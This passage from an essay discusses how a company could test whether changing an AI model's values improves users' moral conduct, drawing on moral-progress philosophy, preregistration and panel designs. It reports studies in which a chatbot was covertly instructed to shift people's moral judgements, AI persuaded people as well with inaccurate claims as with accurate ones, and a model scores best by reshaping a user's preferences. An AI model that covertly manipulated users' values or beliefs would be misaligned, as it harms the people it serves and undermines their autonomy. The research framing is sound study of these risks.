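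Agreement can also have other causes. Hopster explains the trend towards liberal values without appealing to moral truths. He cites socialisation, lessons from history, similar technologies and economies, people's efforts to be consistent, and the need for norms that help globalising societies cooperate. The historian Christopher Brown said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that a persistent effort to ban slavery took hold only once. This counts against the view that abolition was inevitable, but it is compatible with the slow and unreliable tendency that Huemer describes.

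This objection is much stronger for an AI assistant than for the history of slavery. If hundreds of millions of people consult the same assistant, they may come to agree because it gave them all the same answer. They would agree even if that answer were wrong, so their agreement is poor evidence of truth. A researcher would learn more by checking whether users move closer to the judgment of informed outsiders who have not discussed the case with any assistant.

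### Where the accounts agree and where they part

We can test the update without settling these disputes. Jamieson (2002) notes in *Is There Progress in Morality?* that a partial ordering of states of affairs can be enough to support a claim about progress. We may be sure that one situation is better than another without knowing where a third ranks. Kumar and May, in *Moral Reasoning and Moral Progress*, similarly rely on examples that people with very different theories accept, such as the decline of prejudice. For the candour update, we can look for a result that would count as an improvement on all four accounts.

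More apologies would not be such a result. Suppose 1,000 users ask about a conflict, 500 of them clearly at fault and 500 clearly wronged (the figures are invented). The table compares the old assistant with two possible new ones.

| | Users at fault who apologise | Wronged users who apologise | Total apologies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version | 36% | 20% | 280 |
| New version A | 42% | 20% | 310 |
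| New version B | 42% | 26% | 340 |

Version B produces the most apologies, but version A is better on every account of moral improvement. Version B leads 30 people to apologise to someone who wronged them, which settles the quarrel but leaves them worse off. It partly replaces a bias towards oneself with a bias towards the other person. It also gives the other person more consideration by giving the user less, and it gives those 30 people a false belief about who was at fault.

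Version A has a selective effect: it appears only where there is a moral reason for it. Compared with the old version, it gets 30 more people to put right something they did wrong. That solves a problem between two people, corrects a self-serving judgment, and brings the user's view closer to the truth. It need not extend moral concern to anyone new, but Buchanan and Powell also count better compliance with valid norms as moral improvement. Their exclusion of mere conformity suggests that the apology should come from someone who sees what was wrong, so a user who sends whatever text the assistant supplies may not qualify.

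The agreement covers only cases where the fault is clear. Some families would say that the brother was right to tell their parents about his sister's debts, whatever he had promised her. A study should therefore rest its main claim on clearer wrongs, such as lying to a friend for money.

The accounts of moral improvement disagree about forgiving a serious wrong. Suppose the sister who ran up debts in her brother's name cost him his flat and has never apologised. The new version of the AI asks about her side, he learns that she was addicted to gambling, and he forgives her. Suppose also that the update leads many people in his position to do the same.

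If the two of them can now deal with each other on terms that both accept, Kitcher's account counts in favour of the change. Anderson would want to know which bias was involved. He may have been too angry to see her situation, or his relatives may have pressed him for years to keep the peace, in which case the assistant has only added to the pressure. A simple version of the inclusion account favours forgiveness, since he has readmitted someone he had shut out, but he could take her interests seriously without forgiving her. For a realist, it depends on whether people ought to forgive someone who is not sorry. Huemer's liberalism doesn't settle that question, and respect for the brother's dignity might count against forgiving her.

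Researchers could learn a lot about the forgiveness, including whether it lasted and whether the brother came to regret it. They would still disagree about whether a higher rate of forgiveness was an improvement. The sensible course is to record forgiveness but not use it to judge whether the AI's values improved.

### Whether history can replace the test

*Let's not get ahead of ourselves* (Rehren and Blunden, 2024) argues that we have no idea whether moral reasoning has driven moral progress in the past. If that is right, a company can't avoid much of this work by arguing that its update is probably progress because the new version makes users reason about the other person's side.

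They challenge the claim that reasoning directly causes progress, meaning that large numbers of people reason their way to better beliefs. Reasoning would be an indirect cause if a few people did so and the rest followed through law, prestige or conformity. The main example of the claim is the philosophers Victor Kumar and Richmond Campbell's theory of consistency reasoning, in which people notice that they judge similar cases differently and revise the judgment that is harder to defend. The candid assistant would invite such reasoning by asking the brother how he would feel if his sister had passed on one of his secrets.

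Defenders of the theory rely partly on general evidence that reasoning changes moral beliefs. Kumar and Campbell cite experiments on trolley dilemmas, in which one person dies so that five can live. Participants judged diverting the trolley differently if they had first read about pushing a man into its path, which Kumar and Campbell explain as an attempt to be consistent. Rehren and Blunden reply that other explanations are possible, and that we may learn little about equality or prejudice from trolley dilemmas. The shift in one of the main experiments was also only half a point on a seven-point scale, much smaller than the change needed to turn a defender of slavery into an opponent. Small shifts could add up if people reasoned often and the effects lasted, but Rehren and Blunden know of no study that has followed the same individuals to find out.

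Advocates of reasoning also point to particular episodes, such as the decline of homophobia, and argue that people learned relevant facts and then reasoned from them to better moral beliefs. To show that learning the facts caused the change, they would have to show that the two went together, that the learning came first, and that nothing else caused both. Rehren and Blunden find that they have mostly not done this. For example, they have shown that information became more available, but not that people learned it. The internet has made scientific information much easier to find, yet average scientific knowledge has barely changed.

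Even a real trend across a population can mislead us about the effect of the candour update. Suppose that in one year 30 of every 100 people in a town start using the updated assistant, and 30 of every 100 become more willing to apologise. If only 9 of every 100 did both, that is the overlap we would expect by chance (0.3 × 0.3 × 100), and users would be no more likely than anyone else to have changed. The assistant could still have had an indirect effect, through users who influenced other people, but that would need separate evidence.

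A larger overlap would be more encouraging but not decisive. People may turn to a candid assistant because they have already begun to doubt themselves, or conscientious people may be more likely both to consult it and to apologise.

Kumar and May are more optimistic about reasoning, though in their chapter they respond to pessimists in general and do not answer each of Rehren and Blunden's objections. Some of their evidence has nothing to do with trolley problems. In one experiment, researchers randomly assigned students in an ethics class to study an argument for vegetarianism or an argument for charitable giving, then used meal vouchers to track what they ate. The students who studied the argument for vegetarianism bought slightly more meatless meals over the following weeks. In other experiments, philosophical arguments led people to pledge slightly more to charity. Kumar and May also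 claim that arguments may take years to have their effect, especially among people who trust each other, so a single experiment may miss most of it.

The meal experiment is good evidence that moral arguments can affect conduct, because it measured what people did and the researchers assigned the arguments at random. But the effect was small, and it doesn't show what caused the great historical changes. Kumar and May also use "reasoning" broadly, to include unconscious inference and taking other people's behaviour as evidence of what to do. They concede that it is often unclear whether someone who follows the crowd is treating its behaviour as evidence or merely conforming. Using the word more broadly makes it more plausible that reasoning causes progress, but we then learn less from that claim about any particular way of prompting people to reason.

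So the company cannot infer improvement from the fact that its assistant makes people think. But it is much better placed than a historian to find out whether there was any. Rehren and Blunden observe that researchers may one day have adequate data about episodes of progress that have not happened yet, and a planned value change could be one of these. The company knows when the change will happen, can decide who gets it, and can measure the same people's conduct and reasoning, along with the likely confounding factors, before and after.

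### A claim that could turn out to be false

Researchers usually preregister a study, or publish its plan in advance, because testing enough measures will turn up an apparent effect by chance. If the update did nothing and a team tested 40 unrelated outcomes at the conventional 5% level, the team should expect two false positives on average. With moral claims, researchers can also redescribe an unwelcome change as a good one. A preregistration for a value change therefore has to state what the researchers will measure, which direction is better, and why.

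A draft for the candour update might read as follows. The numerical limits are illustrative.

1. The update is a moral improvement if people who have clearly wronged someone put it right more often, and people with a clear grievance do not take on blame that isn't theirs. We choose this criterion because it follows from accounts of moral progress that otherwise disagree.
2. The participants are adults who bring a conflict with another person to the assistant and agree to take part. We assign them at random to the old version or to a new version that differs in candour and in as little else as possible.
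3. Participants describe the conflict before the assistant's first reply, and we invite the counterparts to give their own account. Independent readers, who do not know which version anyone received, use these accounts to class each user as clearly at fault, clearly wronged or neither.
4. Two outcomes decide the claim. One is the share of users at fault who repair the damage within a follow-up period, provisionally a month. The other is the share of wronged users who apologise for something the readers did not consider a fault.
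5. The claim succeeds if the new version raises repair by more than 2 percentage points and raises unwarranted apologies by less than 2. In each case the whole 95% confidence interval, the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data, must lie on the right side of the limit.
6. The claim is refuted if either interval lies wholly on the wrong side. Any other result leaves it undecided, and we will not describe it as a success.
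7. We will also report whether both parties consider the quarrel settled, whether users judge their own acts as they judge other people's, whether outsiders benefit as much as relatives, and whether users move closer to the judgment of people who have not consulted an assistant. These results cannot rescue a refuted claim.
8. We will report how many users forgive a serious wrong, without treating a rise or a fall as an improvement.

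Readers have to classify each conflict before the user talks to the AI, because candid questions could change how the user tells the story. If the brother mentions the broken confidence only after the new version asks about it, researchers who relied on transcripts would find more users at fault in the new group, and they would no longer be comparing similar people. The draft leaves open how to measure repair and whom to collect that data from.

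The rule about undecided results matters most for harm. For two groups of *n* people with rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, the 95% interval extends on either side of the observed difference by about

1.96 × √[*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n* + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n*].

Suppose repair rises from 36% to 42% while unwarranted apologies stay at 20%. With 5,000 users of each kind on each version, the interval for the change in repair runs from about 4.1 to 7.9 points, and the interval for unwarranted apologies from about −1.6 to 1.6, so the claim succeeds. With 500 users of each kind on each version, the intervals run from about 0 to 12 and from about −5 to 5. The company could then truthfully say it found no significant increase in unwarranted apologies, even though the data would be compatible with an increase of nearly 5 points.

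The limits are moral judgments, and they depend on who uses the assistant. Suppose the limit is 2 points on each side and wronged users outnumber users at fault by three to one. Among 400 users, a 2-point rise in repair means 2 more people make amends, while a 2-point rise in unwarranted apologies means 6 more people accept blame they do not deserve. An update close to both limits would pass the test and do more harm than good. The company would have to set a stricter limit for unwarranted apologies, and it would need to estimate the proportions of the two groups in an earlier sample to know how strict.

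The company should not set the limits alone either, because it has an interest in passing. Anderson's argument is a reason to involve counterparts and people who have accepted blame too readily, although their approval would not by itself make the criterion right. Before the study begins, the researchers could also ask philosophers with rival accounts to sign the claim or record their objections. Someone who thinks an apology prompted by a machine is worthless could refuse to sign and say what result they would count as an improvement instead, such as more apologies from users who had worked out for themselves what they did wrong.

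## When the people judging have been changed by the AI

Asking users would be the easiest way to test the claim, but they may judge by standards that the update gave them. Three months after the candour update, the company could ask the brother whether he treats people better than he used to. Even if he sincerely said yes, he would be judging himself by the standards he holds now.

Some made-up ratings show how this can mislead. Before the update, the brother rated his treatment of his family 7 out of 10. Using the new version, he learned to notice faults he used to miss, and he would now give that conduct a 4. He has apologised more readily since then, so he gives his recent conduct a 6. His ratings have fallen from 7 to 6 although he behaves better. A flattering update could instead raise his ratings by lowering his standards, without any change in his behaviour.

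The company could ask him to rate both periods on the same day. He would then report a rise from 4 to 6, but the rise counts as an improvement only if his new standards are better than his old ones, which is part of what the company wants to find out.

### Moving a moral judgment in five minutes

In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) recruited 53 young people at the University of Hong Kong and asked them to rate how immoral eight events were on a scale from 1 to 9. In one event, a manager promotes a relative who does her job badly. In another, a teacher hits a student's hand with a ruler for falling asleep in class. After each rating, the participant talked to a chatbot for five minutes and then rated the event again.

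In four of the eight rounds, the chatbot discussed the event and had hidden instructions to push the participant's rating up if it had been below 5 and down if it had been above 5. In the other four, a chatbot talked about neutral topics, such as whether the participant preferred cats or dogs. About two weeks later, 47 of the participants rated the events again. The table shows average ratings for the 26 of them who had been pushed in both directions.

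| Conversation | Before | Just after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushed towards strictness | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Pushed towards leniency | 7.49 | 7.10 | 6.97 |
| Neutral topic | 5.40 | 5.40 | 5.37 |

Participants did not find the persuading chatbot significantly more or less likeable or convincing than the neutral one. Teng and colleagues conclude from these ratings that people were unaware of the influence, but they did not ask participants whether they had noticed any. Participants could have noticed the attempt to persuade them and still liked the chatbot.

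The effects may also be smaller than they appear. The sample was small and came from one university, and small studies that find an effect tend to overestimate it. The researchers also chose events that people considered moderately wrong, so that ratings could move either way, and firm convictions would probably move less. Ratings of how much punishment the wrongdoer deserved barely changed.

Another difficulty is that the chatbot always pushed against the participant's first rating. If someone's first rating is unusually high, the next will tend to be lower even without any intervention (regression to the mean). To check for this, Teng and colleagues looked separately at events that participants had rated high or low before a neutral chat. Those ratings did not shift during the session, so regression does not explain the immediate effect. But over the next two weeks the high ratings fell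 significantly, while the ratings that the chatbot had already lowered held steady. That fall closed part of the gap between them, so the evidence for a lasting effect is weaker than the evidence for an immediate one.

The neutral chats also gave participants no chance to think about the event. Perhaps discussing it with anybody for five minutes makes people less extreme, which would have moved ratings in the same directions the chatbot was pushing them. Choosing the chatbot's direction at random, regardless of the participant's first rating, would have separated the effect of discussion from that of the chatbot's persuasion.

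If the effects are real, the same people became stricter about one event and more lenient about another, and still held both views two weeks later, presumably sincerely. The chatbot had chosen each direction by comparing a number with 5, without considering which view was right. People would be just as sincere, and might hold their new views just as long, if a chatbot had helped them see something true. So if the brother still believes in March what the assistant told him in January, the company knows that the change lasted, but not whether it was good.

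### When conduct follows the better persuader

Conduct looks like a safer measure than opinion, because whether a man phoned his sister doesn't depend on his standards, though a good persuader can also change people's conduct.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, had 2,888 online participants each hold a text conversation with Claude Opus 4.6, a professional canvasser, or an AI that talked about something unrelated. Participants could then donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised money for this charity for seven years. Compared with the unrelated conversation, the canvassers raised the average share of the bonus donated by 6.6 percentage points, and Claude raised it by 21.3, or about 21 pence per person.

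The researchers had told the AI to raise donations to Save the Children, and the 21 points measure how well it did so. Giving to Save the Children may well be good, but the same result would not be evidence of good values if someone had told the AI to raise money for a fraud.

Other experiments in the same paper, on British policy questions, suggest why the AI was so persuasive. The more checkable claims a persuader made, the more people changed their minds, and inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones. When more of the claims were inaccurate, participants were almost no more likely to think their partner had made things up. When the researchers limited the AI to the message length and typing speed of human debaters, it was no more persuasive than debaters they had coached.

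The effects also faded. In September 2026, about four and a half months after the donation experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues gave participants another £1 and could no longer detect any effect of the earlier conversation on how much they donated. The original donations, though made with real money, were therefore not evidence of a lasting change in generosity. On the policy questions, the AI's effect shrank from 12.9 points to 1.9 over five to ten months.

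A candid assistant this persuasive could get the brother to apologise whether or not he should. If its verdicts were usually right, repair would rise and his sister would benefit, even if he had learned nothing. If they were often wrong, it would also talk wronged users into apologising. The draft preregistration guards against this by counting unwarranted apologies, but it relies on independent readers to judge which ones were warranted. If those readers use the new version themselves, they may have taken their standards from it.

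### Whose verdict should count

In *Utilitarianism*, as quoted by the University of Vermont, John Stuart Mill calls one pleasure more desirable than another if all or almost all people who have experienced both give it "a decided preference". The company could similarly ask people who have used both versions of the AI which one led them to treat others better.

Most people who have used both versions will have used the new one last, and may favour whatever they are used to. Giving half of them the new version first would correct for this. But all of them have used the new version, so if it has a lasting effect on people's values, every judge has been affected. Mill himself thought that people could lose the capacity for higher pleasures and settle for lower ones. Such people have experienced both kinds, and we can't disqualify them for preferring the lower kind without assuming in advance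 which is better.

Mill also told his judges to set aside any feeling of moral obligation. That makes sense when comparing pleasures, but a value change may alter that very feeling. Even for pleasures, *Books before Chocolate* (2013) argues that Mill's evidence about what people prefer is inconclusive. In *Explanation and Practical Reason* (1989), the philosopher Charles Taylor objects that what people prefer doesn't settle what they ought to value. For example, the fact that a hopeless addict can't help wanting to smoke doesn't show that he ought to.

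Some changes may affect people so deeply that even their own judgment can't settle whether they are better off. L. A. Paul calls an experience personally transformative if it changes your point of view enough to revise your core preferences or how you experience being yourself (quoted in Friedman 2015, *Epistemically Transformative Experience*). In *As Judged by Themselves*, Paul and Sunstein (2025) consider a popular test for laws and policies, which asks whether they make people better off by their own lights. They argue that this test can fail to give a single answer for transformative experiences, because people might be happy with their choice either way. Users of the candid version might be glad it is honest with them, while similar users of the old version might be glad it is loyal.

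One conversation about a quarrel is probably too minor to transform anyone in this sense, though years of taking every quarrel to an assistant might. Paul does find value in transformative choices. According to a passage in Rushton's *Reading L.A. Paul's Transformative Experience*, living with what we choose reveals something to us even when it makes life harder. This may console someone who chose to change, but the brother did not choose the update, and his sister has to live with its effects without learning anything of that kind.

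*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes the problem mathematically. Standard models of AI decision-making score actions with one fixed reward function. In the paper's model, the score depends on the person's cognitive state, θ, which includes preferences, beliefs and emotions. The AI's actions can change θ, so the same action may score badly under the person's original θ and well under the changed one.

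In their example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Bob scores the first exposure at −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he then scores each further exposure at +100. If the AI adds up the scores as Bob gives them, the total after three exposures is −100 + 100 + 100 = 100. The AI therefore scores best by converting him, although he would have refused at the start.

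Different choices of θ have different faults. Using Bob's original preferences protects him here, but if he had started out as a conspiracy theorist, the AI would have a reason to keep him one. Using his final preferences leaves the AI free to turn him into someone easy to please. Using the preferences he would have developed without the AI allows for ordinary growth, but gives no credit to an AI that helps him improve further.

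Carroll and colleagues suggest a cautious rule. An AI's policy π is unambiguously desirable if every state θ that the person could reach rates it at least as highly as it rates the AI doing nothing:

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(π_noop) for every θ.

EU_θ is the expected total reward, scored from state θ, and π_noop is the policy of doing nothing. Among the policies that pass, the rule picks one that cannot be improved for any θ without making it worse for another. The rule is too cautious, since one dissenting self can block a change. In Bob's case, only doing nothing passes. That seems right for conspiracy theories but would seem wrong if the same numbers described piano lessons that a child hates at first and later loves. Carroll and colleagues make the same general point, that the influence can look desirable when the same mathematics describes a different situation.

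### Three panels

Researchers can't trust any one group of judges alone, but they can learn something from whether different groups agree. Bob's original preferences correspond roughly to those of people who have not yet used the new version, his final preferences to those of people who have, and the preferences he would have had anyway to those of people who never use it. For the candour update, the procedure might run as follows.

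1. Researchers take cases from the preregistered trial, some from users of the old version and some from users of the new one.
2. An editor who does not know the version reduces each case to a short factual description. For example: "He told their parents about debts she had mentioned in confidence. Four days later he phoned her, said he had been wrong and asked what she wanted them to know." The description leaves out the assistant and the wording of any apology, because apologies written with the same assistant may sound alike.
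3. Researchers recruit judges from among the other users, who all still have the old version, and divide them at random into three panels. The before-exposure panel judges the cases at once. The after-exposure panel gets the new version and judges the same cases three months later. The never-exposed panel keeps the old version and also judges them three months later.
4. For each case, judges say whether the user treated the other person as they should have. They also guess which version the user had. If they guess much better than chance, the blinding has failed.

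The never-exposed panel helps separate the AI's effect from other influences during the three months. If a popular television series about family betrayal made everybody stricter about broken confidences, this panel's verdicts would change too. Its members may have used the old version or a rival assistant, so "never exposed" means only that they weren't exposed to the new values. People who use no assistant would make a useful fourth panel, but they may differ from users in age and many other ways.

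Suppose the panels give the following invented results, where each figure is the percentage of cases in which judges approved of how the user behaved.

| Panel | Conduct under old version | Conduct under new version | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before exposure | 48% | 60% | +12 |
| After exposure | 45% | 59% | +14 |
| Never exposed | 47% | 58% | +11 |

Two of the three panels had not used the new version, so it did not produce this approval. The result also satisfies a rough form of the rule for unambiguous desirability. This form is rough because three panels stand in for every state a person could reach, and the old version stands in for doing nothing.

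The three panels' agreement shows that the verdict does not depend on the update, but all three could still be wrong, for instance if they all believe that a wronged sister should apologise to keep the peace. To show that their shared standard is a good one, the researchers still need a criterion they can defend on other grounds, such as the one that the four accounts of moral progress agree on.

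Now suppose the results are these instead.

| Panel | Conduct under old version | Conduct under new version | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before exposure | 48% | 45% | −3 |
| After exposure | 44% | 61% | +17 |
| Never exposed | 47% | 43% | −4 |

With 1,000 independent judgments behind each percentage, the 95% interval around each difference is about ±4.4 points. It would be wider if a few cases or judges supplied many of the judgments. The unexposed panels therefore see no clear difference between the versions, while the exposed panel sees a large improvement. Because people were assigned to panels at random, the 21-point gap between the exposed and never-exposed panels estimates how much exposure changed people's judgment.

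A company that surveyed only users of the new version would report a 17-point improvement. Once an update has reached everyone, almost all the judges the company can easily find are users of the new version.

### When only the exposed approve

The second table does not prove manipulation. People who have just given up a prejudice will approve of things that people who still hold it do not, and at first no one else will share their approval. To tell learning from manipulation, researchers have to examine how the judges changed their minds.

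Taylor argues that we can sometimes recognise a change of view as an improvement directly, because it removed a contradiction, cleared up a confusion or brought in a relevant factor that the person had ignored. His example is Pete, who screamed at his parents, treated his younger siblings arrogantly and constantly felt cheated. Pete had a confused sense that the family owed him more because he was the eldest. Once he recognised that he believed this, he could no longer believe it, and he now thinks his behaviour was unjustified. Taylor claims only that Pete's new view is better than his old one, and a better view may replace it later. A claim of this kind suits the candour update, since the company only needs to compare two versions.

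Researchers could therefore ask exposed judges why they approve. An answer like "I used to think about whether he meant well, and I forgot that it was her secret" would be more useful than "It just seems more mature," because it identifies an overlooked factor that others can check.

But a persuader can supply overlooked factors selectively. Teng and colleagues told their chatbot to bring up foreseeable harm and neglected alternatives when arguing for a stricter rating, and motives and situational pressure when arguing for a more lenient one. All of these can be relevant. A participant pushed in either direction could truthfully say that the chatbot had raised something they had missed, without knowing what it had left out.

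A fairer test is to show the exposed judges' best reasons to people who have not used the new version. Researchers would check the facts and present the reasons beside the best objections, at equal length, because Hackenburg and colleagues found that people are swayed by the sheer number of claims. Suppose the original panel put conduct under the new version 4 points behind, but a fresh group of never-exposed judges prefers it by 10 points after reading both sides. That would be good evidence that the exposed judges had learned something, because their reasons would have persuaded people whom the update had not influenced. If the difference stayed near −4, the exposed judges' approval would remain unsupported.

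The exposed judges should read the same material. Taylor, following the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre, says that when one scientific theory improves on another, we can convincingly describe the move from the old to the new as a gain in understanding, but not the reverse move. If the exposed judges return to their old opinion as soon as they read the objections, they probably held the new one only because they had heard the arguments for it more recently.

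Even this test can reject a correct judgment. Paul also describes experiences that teach a person something she could not learn any other way, and being honestly challenged about one's own quarrel may be one. The exposed judges might then know something they can't pass on in writing. But people who had been manipulated could say the same, and the researchers couldn't tell the two groups apart. The researchers should therefore report that only exposed judges approved and leave open whether the change was an improvement.

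The company has to plan for the panels before it releases the update. It can interview exposed users at any time, but once everyone has the new version, it can't find out what those users would have thought before they used it.

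## Choosing outcomes that track conduct

The panels can judge only conduct that researchers know about, and the draft preregistration leaves open how to measure repair. After talking to the assistant, the brother might phone his sister, write to her, or do nothing and tell himself the matter is closed. Researchers can ask him, look for traces of what he did, or ask her.

The table lists the main options, starting with those closest to the conversation.

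| Measure | Possible instrument | Main errors | Who has the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated judgement | Rating of how wrong it was to break the confidence | Users repeat the assistant's view or say what sounds good | The company, within minutes |
| Intention | "How likely are you to apologise this week?" | Many people never do what they intend | The company, within minutes |
| Self-reported action | Questionnaire a month later | Poor memory, a wish to look good, generous ideas of what counts | Researchers, for users who reply |
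| Observed action | Records of payments or phone calls | They show that he called but not what he said, and they cover few people | Banks, phone companies and users |
| Effects on other people | Report from the counterpart | Anger, efforts she didn't notice, uneven response rates | Nobody, until researchers ask her |
| Conduct without the assistant | Diary of later conflicts that the user took to no AI | Few events, hard to classify | Users and the people around them |

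The company already has the measures at the top or can easily get them. Those at the bottom are closer to what it wants to know, but they take longer, cost more and cover fewer people.

### Judgements and intentions

Some studies of advice measure only how third parties judge it. In *When AI Gives Advice*, Kumar, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked people experienced in advising others, such as teachers, fitness coaches and counsellors, to compare answers from GPT‑4o and GPT‑5 with popular Reddit comments on posts about self-discipline. The raters did not know which answers came from an AI. They ranked both models above the Reddit comments, by a wider margin when they considered likely long-term benefit. These rankings are informed guesses, because nobody checked whether people who received such advice became more disciplined.

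The user's own judgement is more relevant, but it can change without affecting what the user does. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 people in the UK, in which AI models argued for a real petition in conversations lasting about seven minutes. To count as having signed, participants had to open a separate website, enter their name and email address, agree to receive updates and press a button. These conversations raised the signing rate by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in the other, compared with conversations about a neutral topic.

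The conversations that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. Across the 15 combinations of model and prompt in one experiment, the correlation between the effects on support for the petition and on signing it was 0.05. Across the eight persuasion strategies in the other, it was 0.18. With so few data points, a moderate relationship remains possible, and the 95% interval around the second figure runs from about −0.6 to 0.8. The results for individual strategies are more informative. Giving people facts about the issue was one of the best ways to change their opinions, but it increased signing the least of the eight strategies.

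One explanation, suggested by an exploratory analysis, is that opinions changed mostly among people who had not supported the petition, while signing rose mostly among people who already did. If the brother thinks he did nothing wrong, the candour update might change his mind without leading him to act. If he already knows he owes his sister an apology, the update might prompt him to call her without changing his judgement, and a study of judgements would find no effect.

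These experiments give us a reason not to choose between two versions of an assistant by comparing what users think afterwards. They don't show that opinions never affect conduct. We also can't infer much about how people repair relationships from the size of these effects, because signing a petition during a paid survey is much easier than apologising to a sister.

### What people say they did

The next step is to ask people later what they did. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial with 2,302 UK adults, run by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of nine conditions. In eight, participants spent 20 minutes talking to GPT‑4o about a problem with their health, career or relationships, and the conditions differed in the instructions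 and personal information the model received. In the ninth, the control, participants talked to it about a hobby or interest. About 95% of participants returned two to three weeks later and said whether they had followed the advice.

Of those who had discussed a personal problem, 75.6% said they had followed the chatbot's advice, and 59.5% of the controls, who had only talked about hobbies, said the same. Without the control group, the first figure would have suggested that the chatbot had a very large influence.

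Many of the controls may have been telling the truth. The chatbot made suggestions in the hobby conversations too, and some, such as reading another book by a favorite author, are easy to follow. Other controls may have counted something they would have done anyway, misremembered, or given the answer they thought the researchers wanted. Nobody observed what participants did, so we can't tell how many of the reports were false. But 75.6% clearly overstates what the personal discussions added. The 16-point difference is a better estimate, although it is also based entirely on self-reports.

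A control group helps only if both groups exaggerate to the same extent. The candour update might make its users exaggerate more, because people may be more willing to claim they have apologised when the assistant treats apologising as the decent thing to do. The table gives an invented example, with figures per 100 users at fault.

| | Repaired the damage | Repaired it and say so | Did not, but say they did | Total who say they did |
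|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old version | 36 | 34 | 26 | 60 |
| New version, if conduct improves | 42 | 40 | 23 | 63 |
| New version, if only claims change | 36 | 34 | 29 | 63 |

In both of the lower rows, the company would see reported repair rise from 60% to 63%, even though six more people in every hundred have made amends in one case and no additional people have in the other. A larger sample would not help tell the two cases apart, because it would only make the 63% figure more precise.

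More specific questions would reduce the exaggeration. Researchers could ask the brother when he last spoke to his sister, what he said about the debts and what she answered, instead of asking whether he followed the advice. The questions should also not mention the assistant. This makes it less obvious which answers the researchers hope for, and lets them count people who apologised without being advised to.

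### Why well-being does not settle it

Luettgau and colleagues also combined ten questionnaires, covering mood, sleep, anxiety and other subjects, into one well-being score. Immediately after the conversation, participants who had discussed a personal problem scored slightly lower than those who had talked about hobbies, but two to three weeks later there was no detectable difference. Participants who said they had followed the advice reported larger gains in well-being than those who said they had not, but this was just as true of the controls. People who are ready to change something in their lives may both follow advice and feel better, or people who like to give encouraging answers may do so about both.

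Most people said they had followed the advice, but receiving it left them no better off than chatting about hobbies. A high rate of compliance is therefore not evidence that the advice was good. It may even reflect flattery, since an exploratory analysis found that participants were more likely to report following the advice when the model had flattered them more. This is only a correlation, but it suggests the candour update could improve the advice and still reduce the share of people who follow it.

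Even a lasting rise in well-being would not have shown that people were behaving better. The brother might feel much happier after cutting his sister off, or he might feel worse because he finally understands what he did to her. Most of us would think less of him if that didn't trouble him. Measuring only users' well-being would be inadequate even for utilitarians, who judge actions by the well-being they produce, because they would count the sister's too.

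The company should still measure users' well-being to check for harm, since candour may be hard on someone who is already depressed. This also requires a comparison group. In every condition of the trial, about 6 to 8% of participants became markedly worse on short questionnaires for depression or anxiety, so a company that followed only users of the new version might blame the update for a similar rate of decline.

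### What people do when there is a record

Researchers can avoid some of these problems if the behaviour leaves a record. In *Do Ethics Classes Influence Student Behavior?*, Schwitzgebel (2013) reviewed research on ethics teaching and found little direct evidence, mainly two laboratory studies of honesty and two studies of donations to student charities. Together, these studies suggested no overall effect. Schwitzgebel later worked with the philosophers Bradford Cokelet and Peter Singer to test whether a class on the ethics of eating meat changed what food students bought. Cokelet and Singer, a well-known advocate of vegetarianism, expected that it would, while Schwitzgebel did not.

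*Do ethics classes influence student behavior?* (Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer, 2020) reports an experiment with 1,332 students, each in one of four large philosophy courses at the University of California, Riverside. For one week, about half of the discussion groups read an article arguing that it is wrong to eat meat from factory farms and debated it for 50 minutes. The other half read and debated an argument for giving to charity. All students could also watch a related video.

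Among purchases of at least $4.99, a threshold that excluded most snacks, the share containing meat fell from 52% to 45% in the groups that had studied meat and stayed at 52% in the groups that had studied charity. Few students, if any, became vegetarians, so the fall seems to reflect many students buying a little less meat.

Kumar and May rely on this experiment with meals, and its details affect how strong its evidence is. The researchers had planned to track students' choices with $10 vouchers for a campus restaurant. Only a third of the students used the vouchers, and in each group 10% of those who did chose a vegetarian meal. The decline appeared instead in card receipts. The researchers obtained these later, could not preregister an analysis of them, and had them for only 495 students. Assignment was close to random in the spring courses but not in the autumn ones, and all the teachers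 who led the discussions of meat were vegetarians who had volunteered for the topic.

The follow-up removed some of these doubts. Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2023), in *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics*, preregistered the main tests and used mostly non-vegetarian teachers. Among students who took the class, meat fell from 51% to 42% of the larger purchases, while it stayed about the same among other students (52% before and 53% after). The researchers had receipts for only 113 of the students who took the class, and they did not randomly assign students to it. But two studies with different weaknesses found similar effects, so the teaching probably changed what students bought.

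The receipts also showed that what students said was only weakly related to what they bought. In the first study, the correlation between agreeing that factory-farmed meat is unethical and the share of a student's purchases that contained meat was only −0.13. For saying they planned to choose other food, it was −0.22. The opinion therefore accounted for under 2% of the variation in that share, and the plan for about 5%. Some of this weakness must come from the records, because a few campus purchases give only a rough picture of a student's diet. In the follow-up, students who agreed to eat factory-farmed meat at most once a week for the next month still had meat in 32% of their larger purchases, compared with 47% for students who had not agreed.

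Apologies don't appear in sales records. The brother's phone might show that he called his sister, and a bank statement might show that a man repaid money he had lied to get. Such records would be useful for checking what users say, but they show very little of what passes between two people.

Consent is also a bigger problem for a study of repair. The students never learned that researchers had examined their purchases. The university's ethics board approved this, and the researchers removed names and argued that buying a restaurant meal is not very private. Phone calls after a family quarrel are very private, so a study of repair would need permission from everyone whose records it used, and people who give permission may be unusually conscientious.

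### A change in conduct that only some call better

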